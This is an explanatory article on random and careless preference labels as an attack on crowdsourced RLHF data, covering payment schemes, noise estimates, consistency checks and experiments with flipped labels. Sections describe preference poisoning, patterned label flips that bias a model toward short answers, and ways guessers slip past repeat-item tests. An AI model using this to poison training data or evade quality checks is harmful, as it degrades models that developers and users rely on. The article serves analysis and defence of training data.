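# Random feedback as an attack on crowdsourced preference data, and whether payment schemes can deter it

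## What is random feedback, and when is it an attack?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's opinions of what the models write. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. That choice is a preference label, and developers collect many of them. Random feedback consists of preference labels that a contributor gives without regard to the answers, for example by tossing a coin.

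Developers pay for some of their preference labels, and some platforms accept contributions from anyone who opens an account. A contributor on such a platform can choose labels at random, collect the payment and add noise to the data the model learns from.

### From one choice to a tuned model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects preference labels and trains a second model on them, and finally tunes the language model to get higher scores from the second model.

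In one of the book's examples, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Answer A is sympathetic and suggests one quick practice run; answer B tells the user to stop overthinking it. A contributor picks A. The form may ask for more detail than a choice between the two. Anthropic's early interface, as Lambert describes it, had an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but the researchers still reduced the response to a binary signal for training. The training record therefore holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not whether the contributor read either answer.

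The second model, the reward model, gives every answer a numerical score, r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If A scores 2 points more than B, A wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, and each label pushes the scores in favour of the answer that the contributor chose. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model assigned to that choice, so less probable choices push harder. With a gap of 2, a vote for A gives a push of 0.12 and a vote for B gives a push of 0.88. A contributor who tosses a coin casts both votes equally often, which on average moves the two scores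 closer together.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No contributor has to look at these answers. Whatever the reward model learned from the labels, right or wrong, also affects how the language model answers prompts that no contributor saw.

Developers can also tune a language model without a reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the same records of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, and the same Bradley-Terry formula. It replaces the reward r with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability under the language model and its probability before tuning. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so a random label affects the language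 model directly instead of through a reward model.

### Who supplies the labels, and what they get for it

Many teams use judgements by other AI models instead of human labels, and according to Lambert, how much of each goes into the latest models is unknown. Professional workforces produce the human-labelled datasets for the most popular models. A developer signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on detailed instructions and receives the labels in weekly batches. A contract worth about $500,000 over six weeks is one of the smaller ones. Buyers expect to discard much of the early batches.

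The annotators behind such contracts often earn an hourly rate. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that people who train AI earn an average of $31 an hour, with $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Those figures come from Mercor, which places experts with AI laboratories and puts its own average at $111. Under hourly pay, an annotator who labels at random earns no more by working faster, but can still be idle on the clock. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told Mint for *Job seekers find a new source of income* that some contractors had used AI to critique the AI.

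Workers in open crowds are paid per task, so they earn more by working faster. The best-known marketplace of this kind, Amazon Mechanical Turk, closed on September 30, 2026, after 21 years. Amazon gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Buyers had 30 days to approve or reject finished work, and Mechanical Turk approved it automatically if they did nothing. A worker who guessed was therefore paid unless the buyer noticed and rejected the work in time.

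Users' votes are a by-product of chatbot use. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, get free access to the models and may vote on pairs of answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, counted just over two million such votes by October 2024. The site doesn't pay for votes, so a bored visitor, who has little reason to vote carefully, also has no financial reason to vote at random in bulk.

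Yupp, a start-up that launched in 2025, added the financial reason. It showed users answers from several models side by side, gave them credits for their feedback, and sold the resulting preference data to AI laboratories. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at launch that better feedback earned more credits. In Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, the reviewer could not tell how Yupp set the amounts, but noticed that ticking more feedback options earned more, which does not necessarily make the feedback better. A round usually earned up to 250 credits, or 25 cents, and payouts were capped at $10 a day and $50 a month. Yupp signed up 1.3 million users and shut down less than a year after launch, according to Failory's *paid to use ai*.

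Some networks pay contributors in cryptocurrency tokens. Sapien's rules, titled *Proof of Quality*, require a contributor to lock up some of the network's tokens before taking on complex tasks. Another contributor with a higher reputation score reviews the work. If it passes, the contributor earns tokens; if it fails, the contributor can lose part of the locked sum, up to 25% for repeated problems and up to all of it for fraud. Sapien's chief executive, Stone (2026), argues in a blog post also titled *Proof of Quality* that paying per task makes people favour speed over accuracy, and that locked funds will filter out those who guess. He is selling the system and offers no measurements. In February 2026 the system was running on a test network, and its first application was image labelling. A second network, Reppo, advertises preference data for RLHF and DPO from voters who hold its tokens.

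Now that the largest paid crowd and Yupp are both gone, there are probably fewer places where people can get paid for guessing. Some remain, and token networks are deliberately trying to create more, where anyone can join and participants put money at risk instead of being supervised by a manager.

A contributor's net gain there depends on the payment, the transaction costs and any lost deposit. The payment is the money, tokens or points that the platform gives for labels. (Much of the literature calls this a reward, which is easy to confuse with the reward model.) A transaction cost is what it costs to submit a contribution, apart from the effort of judging. Yupp's users, for example, spent credits on every prompt. The Ethereum blockchain charges a fee for every operation, metered in units of gas. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026)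 reports that registering one participant used 92,647 units. The participant pays that fee once per account, so the registration cost per contribution falls as the participant contributes more. A deposit, or stake, is money that a contributor puts down with a submission and loses if the platform judges the submission bad.

Honest contributors and guessers pay the same nonrefundable transaction cost. A deposit can cost guessers more, but only to the extent that someone can tell their labels from honest ones.

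### Four sources of bad labels

Random feedback is hard to identify because labels that go against the general opinion have several origins. Some come from honest disagreement. Developers use preferences for questions with no correct answer; *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book gives the choice between two poems as an example. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates who were interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students rated answers to open-ended questions on five criteria, such as reasoning and writing style. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest of the twenty results was 0.27, and five were below zero. The study was tiny, and the students rated separate qualities, whereas arena users choose between whole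 answers. Still, the students were motivated, so their disagreement was probably honest.

Some bad labels come from careless contributors, who mean to do the job but are tired, skim, or pick the longer answer. A guesser submits random feedback to collect payment with little effort. A saboteur gains from changing or damaging the model, regardless of what the platform pays.

Some of the people called saboteurs only want the finished model to suit their own tastes, so the word is harsh for them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies contributors who exaggerate their preferences for this reason. With existing methods, one such person in a group can be enough to leave the model substantially misaligned. Other saboteurs are plainly hostile. Changing labels in order to steer a model is usually called *preference poisoning*. *Efficient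 Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that the effect of one corrupted label is hard to trace, because labels are discrete and shape the model only indirectly.

Honest disagreement, carelessness and guessing all look much the same in the data, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Suppose that attentive contributors prefer A to B 88% of the time, a score gap of 2. Now let a fifth of all labels come from coin-tossers. A's share drops to 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50%, about 80%. A crowd of careful people would produce the same 80% for a pair with a gap of 1.4, and so would a crowd of well-meaning people who each lose concentration on every fifth pair and click anywhere. The count of votes is identical in all these cases. (The random share, the fraction of labels that are random feedback, is 20% in this example. The flip rate, the fraction of labels that end up reversed,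 is only about 10%, since half of the coin tosses land on the answer that the contributor would have picked anyway.)

Random votes are easier to tell from honest disagreement when an account has a longer record. Honest people disagree mostly on close pairs, while someone voting at random agrees with others only about half the time, even on easy pairs. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall ranking of models that each user's votes imply, because people who disagree on single examples tend to agree more on the ranking. This doesn't work for an account with only a handful of labels. A saboteur can also avoid detection by voting only on open-ended prompts, where nobody expects agreement.

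It would be a mistake for a platform to dock the pay of everyone who departs from the majority, because honest contributors can produce the same labels as random ones. Disagreement on a close pair shows the developer that the two answers are about equally good, which is why Zhao and colleagues insist that such votes are not "noise". A contributor who loses money for an honest minority opinion will soon learn to report what the majority is likely to think. Wrongful accusations also cost people money. Dagens PS reports one worker's complaint of losing an account, and $3,000 in unpaid work, over accusations of cheating that the worker denies.

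Careless contributors may need clearer instructions, shorter sessions, or a request to write down their reasons, which prompts them to think or abstain. Guessers respond to payment because they take part for the money. Saboteurs may not respond to it at all, since someone who stands to gain enough from a changed model will accept losing a deposit.

### When the word "attack" fits

Researchers differ on when random feedback counts as an attack. Sendros and colleagues study federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the updates. They include sending random noise to collect payment among the things an adversary may do. Zhao and colleagues reserve "adversarial" for people who try to push a particular model up the ranking, and call random voters "apathetic". Payment explains most of the difference, since an apathetic visitor to an unpaid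 website isn't taking anyone's money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) combines the two concerns by assuming that workers will misreport whenever it brings them more influence or more payment.

A reasonable rule is that random feedback is an attack when the contributor knows that the labels don't depend on the answers and submits them anyway to get a payment meant for judgement. This rule excludes the tired annotator and the bored visitor. It also excludes a competitor who submits random labels to spoil a rival's model, which is certainly an attack, but is sabotage and not done for the payment. The platform cannot observe what a contributor knows, so it has to infer intent from signs such as volume, speed, or a hundred accounts with the same habits.

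Under this rule, the guesser attacks the payment fund. Damage to the model is a side effect that the guesser doesn't care about. A payment scheme, which sets what each contribution earns, could therefore deter guessers by making guessing unprofitable, since they would then have no reason to stay.

This raises three questions, which researchers have mostly studied separately. Is guessing profitable after the contributor has covered transaction costs and risked a deposit? Can a payment scheme make guessing unprofitable without driving away honest contributors, who often disagree with one another? And is the model still made worse by random feedback that the scheme fails to stop, or by people whom payment doesn't influence?

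## How common is random or careless feedback?

Outsiders have little data for estimating how many annotators guess. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, no developer of an open model had by 2026 released all of its human preference data along with the methods behind it. Researchers therefore look for signs of carelessness in public datasets, but most of the signs they find have several possible causes.

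### Labels that a program flags as wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called Cleanlab to estimate the noise in five public datasets. Cleanlab flags labels that differ from a model's confident predictions. The model is usually trained on part of the data and then used to predict the labels of the rest. The estimated noise ratio is the share of all samples that are flagged.

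| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These ratios are a poor guide to how many people guessed. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so they contain no human carelessness, but Cleanlab flagged a larger share of them than of HelpSteer's, which came from people. SHP, which has the highest ratio, takes its preferences from unpaid votes on Reddit comments.

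The two highest figures are also hard to believe as flip rates. The share of random labels is about twice the flip rate, so if random labeling had flipped 47.77% of the labels in SHP, about 96% of its labels would be random. For HH-RLHF, the share would be 78%.

A more likely explanation is a mismatch in the kind of label. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from a score for each answer, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If the researchers gave Cleanlab single answers from these comparisons, a mediocre answer that beat a terrible one would look wrongly labelled even though the contributor chose well. They describe the procedure too briefly to show whether they did this.

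Cleanlab can also miss random feedback. If a contributor chooses at random and happens to pick the better answer, the label is correct and there is no error to flag. If the two answers are close in quality, the model can't confidently predict which is better, so neither label contradicts a confident prediction. A ratio of 1.44% is therefore weak evidence that contributors were careful, although Pan and colleagues treat the three datasets with low ratios as reliable ground truth for their experiments. They don't report having human readers check the flags.

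Pan and colleagues mention inattentive crowd workers who give random feedback as one cause of noise, along with fatigue, subjective bias and errors by AI judges. The flags don't separate these causes. Pan and colleagues also expect more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts. Someone who answers at random is wrong just as often on easy prompts, so a breakdown by difficulty would have helped distinguish random feedback from other errors, which a single ratio per dataset can't do.

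### People who contradict themselves

Another way to look for random feedback is to ask the same person the same question twice. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. The person has no opinion but gives one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the same thing happens when people rate the output of language models.

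They first searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, for cases where someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person had given a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot, which depend on what comes to mind. One person gave an 87 and later a 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreading or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

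The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a small set that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so the figure doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The researchers also estimated how often people are inconsistent in PRISM overall, but their figures, 19.9% in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix, are too far apart to be much use.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be if an AI answered various prompts. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be asking for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave a 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and a 0 to the same request in other technical terms.

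All of these people had passed the attention checks in PluriHarms, because the dataset excludes those who failed. The remaining people also told clear cases apart. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inattention alone can't explain the inconsistency. They are probably right, although someone who passes an attention check can still skim the next prompt. So a platform can screen out careless people and still collect labels that look partly random.

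### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure may show how much damage bad annotators do, but that depends on how the researchers identified the inconsistent ones.

They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they calculated how much the person's ratings varied within the theme, then divided this by the variation to expect from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random:

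inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random selection

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's ratings. A lower ratio means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. The researchers then split the annotators at the median, so "the most inconsistent" are half of the group. To imitate the small panels that developers use, they repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50.

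The verdict differed from the full vote on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues don't show how they calculated 18.6% from these counts. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11%, while both counts together would come to 18.7%. If they added the two counts, the 18.6% figure overstates how often the verdict changes when a developer removes the less consistent half.

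Whichever number is right, it doesn't measure the share of prompts that random raters spoiled. A random rater will have a ratio near 1, but so will a careful rater who judges each prompt on its details, giving a mild question about self-injury a low rating and a graphic one a high rating. Removing half of the annotators at random would probably also change some verdicts, since close votes depend on who takes part.

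On average, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent people lean towards leniency, so their inconsistency isn't just noise that cancels out. But random answers could also contribute to this gap, because someone who picks numbers between 0 and 100 at random averages about 50, which looks lenient next to people who rate most prompts as harmful.

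The distribution of the ratios is the study's best evidence against a large group of guessers. Most people's ratings had more structure than a random selection, and the ratios varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation, so a platform couldn't use them to screen people in advance. The participants had passed attention checks and were rating single prompts, so the results could be quite different for an open crowd choosing between two answers for money.

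### Why disagreement is not a count of guessers

People who give consistent answers still disagree with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts 100 examples of disagreement from each of two preference datasets by cause. Some people want longer answers than others, or prefer a different layout. People also disagree about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, and about which of two refusals is better. Errors in a chatbot's answer cause disagreement too, because some people miss them or mind them less than others do.

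A rating form can make contributors state a preference they don't have. An eight-point scale, like the one in Anthropic's early interface, has no midpoint, so a contributor who finds two answers equally good still has to pick one. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT in which he had to choose between two nearly identical answers. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets visitors declare a tie. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a paper on modeling disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which is the only kind a model can learn from.

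Two honest people who never guess can still disagree on more than a third of pairs. Suppose each sides with the majority on 75% of pairs, independently of the other. Both side with the majority on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs, and both go against it on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. Each pair has only two options, so they agree in both cases, or on 62.5% of pairs in total, and disagree on the other 37.5%.

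Researchers see roughly 62.5% agreement in practice. If people choose both options equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 62.5% corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is close to the highest value among the students in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

A crowd with many guessers can produce the same 62.5%. Let s be the random share and p the probability that an honest contributor sides with the honest majority. Two labels from different contributors then agree with probability

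agreement = 1/2 + 2 × [(1 − s) × (p − 1/2)]²

The agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out how many labels are random. Two people labeling the same comparison would agree 62.5% of the time if nobody guessed and honest people sided with the majority 75% of the time. The rate would be the same if 29% of labels were random and honest people sided with the majority 85% of the time, or if half of all labels were random and honest people never disagreed.

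The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs are so easy that honest people always agree and the other half are toss-ups, each person still sides with the majority 75% of the time, but two people agree on 75% of pairs instead of 62.5%. Agreement will therefore fall when a platform switches to harder prompts, even if its contributors are just as careful as before.

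### Spam at labelling companies

Internal documents from Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, are more direct evidence that people get paid for worthless work. According to Futurism, the business magazine *Inc.* obtained the documents, which describe a programme that trained Google's AI systems and was meant to employ experts in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam: gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning. Scale AI still paid them in many cases.

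This happened in a managed programme for a large customer, so professional supervision doesn't reliably stop spam. But the documents give no rate beyond "many cases", and they describe written work. A reviewer can recognise gibberish on sight, but a random choice between two answers looks the same as a considered one, so companies probably catch a smaller share of guessed preference labels than of written spam.

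TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found other Scale AI files that anyone with a link could open. Spreadsheets listed contractors by their private email addresses, with remarks such as "low quality" and "cheating". Other files named people whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The files confirm that Scale AI believed some of its contractors were cheating, but the mistaken bans are a reason to doubt that all of them were.

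### Measuring it on one's own platform

A platform can learn more about its own contributors by showing them some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, until each person has seen 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Someone who chooses between two answers by tossing a coin repeats their earlier choice half the time. If a test repeats 20 comparisons and requires at least 15 matches, this person passes about 2% of the time. A contributor who makes the same choice 90% of the time fails only about 1% of the time, so the test separates these two people well. It is much less fair to an honest person who works on close pairs and makes the same choice 70% of the time, because that person fails 58% of the time.

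Guessers can also get around the test. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer is perfectly consistent unless the platform swaps the positions, and someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent even then. At a repeat rate of 5%, a contributor has to submit 400 labels before the platform has 20 repeats, so a guesser can collect payment for several hundred labels and leave before then.

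Repeated questions can't distinguish deliberate guessing from fatigue, since a tired contributor can score as badly as one who never read the answers. Deliberate guessing is probably more common in open crowds that pay per task than among the screened volunteers and employees behind most public datasets, because guessers in open crowds have more to gain and less supervision. Nobody has published a measurement of the difference, so anyone calculating what guessing earns, or how it affects a model, has to try a range of values for the share of feedback that is random.

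## How much does random feedback damage the trained model?

Random feedback favours neither answer, so it makes a crowd's preferences look weaker without reversing them. The size of this effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt labels mostly agree with the result. The calculation no longer holds when careless labels follow a pattern. Even when it does hold, random feedback can still be a problem for ranking models that are nearly tied.

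### What random labels do to a preference

Let p again be the probability that an honest contributor prefers the more popular of two answers, and s the random share. Random labels favour the popular answer half the time, so the observed preference is

p′ = (1 − s) × p + s/2

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − s) × (p − 1/2)

If a share s of the labels is random, the popular answer's margin over one half is multiplied by 1 − s, so that answer keeps its majority unless every label is random. For example, if 70% of honest people prefer answer A, a random share of 20% lowers A's observed support to 66%, and a random share of 50% lowers it to 60%.

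Finding the majority now takes more labels. Chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so a margin that is smaller by the factor 1 − s calls for about 1/(1 − s)² times as many. That is 1.56 times as many at a random share of 20%, and 4 times as many at 50%. For the 70–30 pair, about 15 honest labels give the majority a 95% chance of picking A. With a fifth of the labels random it takes about 25, and with half of them random about 65. (These numbers grow slightly faster than the formula predicts, because an even split also fluctuates more than a lopsided one. The formula is most accurate for close pairs.)

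If 20% of labels are random, 100 labels are about as useful as 64 honest ones. Removing the guessers' labels would leave 80 honest ones, so guessers also make other people's labels less useful. Suppose a developer pays $50,000 for 100,000 labels and a fifth of them are random. Guessers receive $10,000, but the dataset is only as useful as $32,000 worth of honest labels, so the developer loses $18,000, nearly twice what the guessers earned.

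Developers rarely collect 15 labels for one pair, and many datasets have only one label per pair. A reward model compensates by pooling evidence from similar pairs, so roughly the same factor applies to the whole dataset.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the noise in preferences. They are partly right about random feedback, because the observed margin stays too small however many labels the developer buys, although more labels do reveal which answer is ahead. In their application, a language model helps decide which mothers a health programme should phone. The datasets are small, so buying a few times more labels may not be possible anyway.

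### Smaller score gaps, with a ceiling

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an observed preference p′ corresponds to a score gap of ln(p′ / (1 − p′)). Even if honest people all prefer the same answer, p′ can't rise above 1 − s/2, because half of the random labels go to the other answer. The learned gap therefore can't exceed ln((2 − s) / s).

| Gap with honest labels only | Learned gap at 20% random | Learned gap at 50% random |
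|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Random labels shrink small gaps between answers' scores roughly in proportion, but they cap large ones. If half the labels are random, an answer that almost everyone rejects looks only slightly worse than one that most people mildly dislike.

This also affects the last training step, in which developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves far from its original behaviour. If all scores shrink by 20% and the penalty stays the same, tuning changes the model less. The developer can correct for uniform shrinkage by cutting the penalty by 20%, but this doesn't help with the ceiling, because the differences in score between bad and terrible answers have mostly gone.

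The ceiling applies to a reward model with unlimited labels. In a finite dataset, a guesser's wrong label may be the only label for its pair, so no honest votes offset it. The training loss for that label is −ln(sigmoid(gap)), where the gap is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for labels that also record how strong a preference is. Once a model orders all its training examples correctly, scaling everything up always lowers the loss. A network large enough to memorise single examples can therefore become very confident in a worse answer because one guesser clicked on it.

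Ordinary reward models do become this confident. Afsharrad and colleagues trained one with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. On the test pairs it got wrong, it scored the worse answer 3.8 points higher on average, and as much as 20 points higher in some cases. A gap of 20 points implies that only about one person in 500 million would prefer the other answer, and no collection of human labels could justify that much confidence. They hadn't added any random labels, so ordinary flaws in the dataset and training were enough to cause the overconfidence. Developers can limit memorisation by going through the data only a few times.

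### Reward models trained on spoiled labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested random labels directly on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people graded pairs of answers on seven levels, from much worse to much better. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the labels with random grades and trained a reward model each time. Three of the seven grades favour one answer, three favour the other, and one is a tie. Randomizing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of all labels and turns roughly another 4% into ties.

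RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy was 84.3% without added noise. It fell to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random, 75.7% at 50% and 72.2% at 75%. With only random labels it was 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the main text of the paper, the researchers describe performance at 25% as matching the clean model. This is true on the second benchmark, RM-Bench, where the scores were 65.5% and 65.4%, but RewardBench accuracy fell by 3.9 points. A difference of that size is hard to interpret because the researchers report only one score per setting, and scores also varied erratically in a milder test, in which they moved grades up or down by one level. Shifting 75% of the grades gave 80.8%, while shifting all of them gave 84.6%.

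In the milder test, the researchers moved grades by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. Even when they did this to every label, accuracy was as good as with clean data. A platform that checks its contributors should therefore worry more about which answer they pick than about how strongly they say they prefer it.

Random labels did the most damage on difficult pairs. With 75% of labels random, accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary conversations fell from 94.1% to 87.2%. On its harder conversations, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 54.8%, barely better than chance. The derivation predicts this pattern if the responses in harder pairs are also closer in score, since those pairs have little margin to lose.

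Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) report similar resilience for DPO in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on Anthropic's HH dataset after flipping some of the labels. Without flips, the trained model favoured the answer that people had preferred in 63.3% of unseen pairs. The loss was negligible at flip rates of 10% (62.3%) and 20% (62.9%). At 40%, the highest flip rate tested and equivalent to a random share of 80%, the figure fell to 57.0%.

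The starting point of 63.3% already reflected some noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that 25% to 30% of the labels in HH are noisy, although some of that is probably honest disagreement. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 45%, because some flips would correct earlier errors. Wrong labels in the test data also lower the measured accuracy of a good model.

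### Why the damage comes late

Both experiments show small losses at first and larger ones later. Im and Li explain this pattern with a simplified model of preference training. They represent prompts as points in two clusters, and the cluster determines which of two one-word answers is correct. Each training label flips with probability ε.

If the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough labels, the trained model gets almost every new prompt right until ε comes close to one half. If the clusters are loose or close together, errors begin earlier. In both cases the error rate approaches 50% in nearly a straight line as the last useful signal disappears. Keeping errors low takes a number of labels that grows at least as fast as

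1 / (γ² × (1 − 2ε)²)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tight the clusters are. The flip rate ε is half the random share, so 1 − 2ε equals 1 − s. The formula therefore contains the same 1/(1 − s)² as the majority vote on a single pair. It also shows that noise and difficulty multiply. Halving γ quadruples the number of labels, and so does making half of them random.

Im and Li then trained real language models with DPO and two related methods, raising the flip rate in steps from 0 to 50% and averaging ten runs. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on a topic where the two kinds of prompt were far apart in the model's internal representation than on one where they were close together. A 3-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at lower flip rates than an 8-billion-parameter one, and an instruction-tuned version of the larger model did best. The same share of random feedback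 may therefore harm a strong model less than the small ones used in most of these experiments. The theory covers one-word answers and the early part of training, so it explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts particular scores.

### Careless labels that follow a pattern

The same number of wrong labels can do far more damage if they all favor the same kind of answer. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels to make shorter answers win more often than they should. Flipping 10% of the labels this way cut DPO's accuracy from 63.3% to 51.7%, while flipping 40% at random left it at 57.0%.

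Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the flip rate rose past 10%. It was 54.3% at flip rates of 20% and 30%, and 52.0% at 40%, so the exact figure at 10% may be partly luck. But all four results are close to chance. A training loss designed to resist noise did well at 10% but fell below chance at 20%.

Random flips contradict one another across similar pairs and mostly cancel, whereas flips that favour short answers form a simple rule that the model can learn. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points, which suggests that the model also applied this rule to kinds of pairs that the researchers hadn't flipped. The kinds they flipped made up a tenth of the data. If the flips had changed the model's choices only on those pairs, accuracy could have fallen by at most 10 points, even if the model had gone from always right to always wrong on them.

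Guessers may follow a fixed rule, such as picking the shorter answer or the one with more bullet points, because this takes less effort than choosing afresh each time. The errors partly cancel if different guessers follow different rules, but if many follow the same rule, or one person applies it from many accounts, the formula for random labels greatly underestimates the harm. A check that catches random guessers but misses those who follow a rule could leave a developer with fewer guessers but a worse model.

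### What happens to the answers

Reward accuracy measures the damage only indirectly, because users see a chatbot's answers. Cho and colleagues also tested the answers of a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO, on the GPT-4-labelled UltraFeedback dataset, once with the original labels and once with 20% of them flipped, which corresponds to a random share of 40%. They measured each version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's, with an adjustment for length.

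The model won 17.1% of comparisons before preference tuning, 32.1% after tuning on the original labels, and 25.1% after tuning on the flipped ones. Flipping the labels therefore removed almost half of the improvement. The drop is well outside normal variation between training runs, since three further runs on the original labels scored between 30.4% and 33.0%.

The table puts the experiments with random labels on a common scale. For accuracy, the gain is the amount above 50%. For the win rate, it is the improvement over the model before preference tuning.

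| What the researchers measured | Random share | Without added noise | With added noise | Part of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, RewardBench | 25% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 89% |
| Reward model accuracy, RewardBench | 50% | 84.3% | 75.7% | 75% |
| Reward model accuracy, RewardBench | 75% | 84.3% | 72.2% | 65% |
| DPO accuracy on unseen pairs | 20% | 63.3% | 62.3% | 92% |
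| DPO accuracy on unseen pairs | 40% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 97% |
| DPO accuracy on unseen pairs | 60% | 63.3% | 58.5% | 64% |
| DPO accuracy on unseen pairs | 80% | 63.3% | 57.0% | 53% |
| SimPO win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 40% | 32.1% | 25.1% | 53% |

When 40% of the feedback was random, DPO kept nearly all of its accuracy, while the SimPO model lost nearly half of its improvement in answer quality. The two experiments used different models, data and training methods, so the difference may not be due only to measuring accuracy in one and answer quality in the other. Still, answer quality is likely to suffer more, because accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, and random labels rarely change that. They do shrink the gap between the two scores, which affects how far tuning moves the language model.

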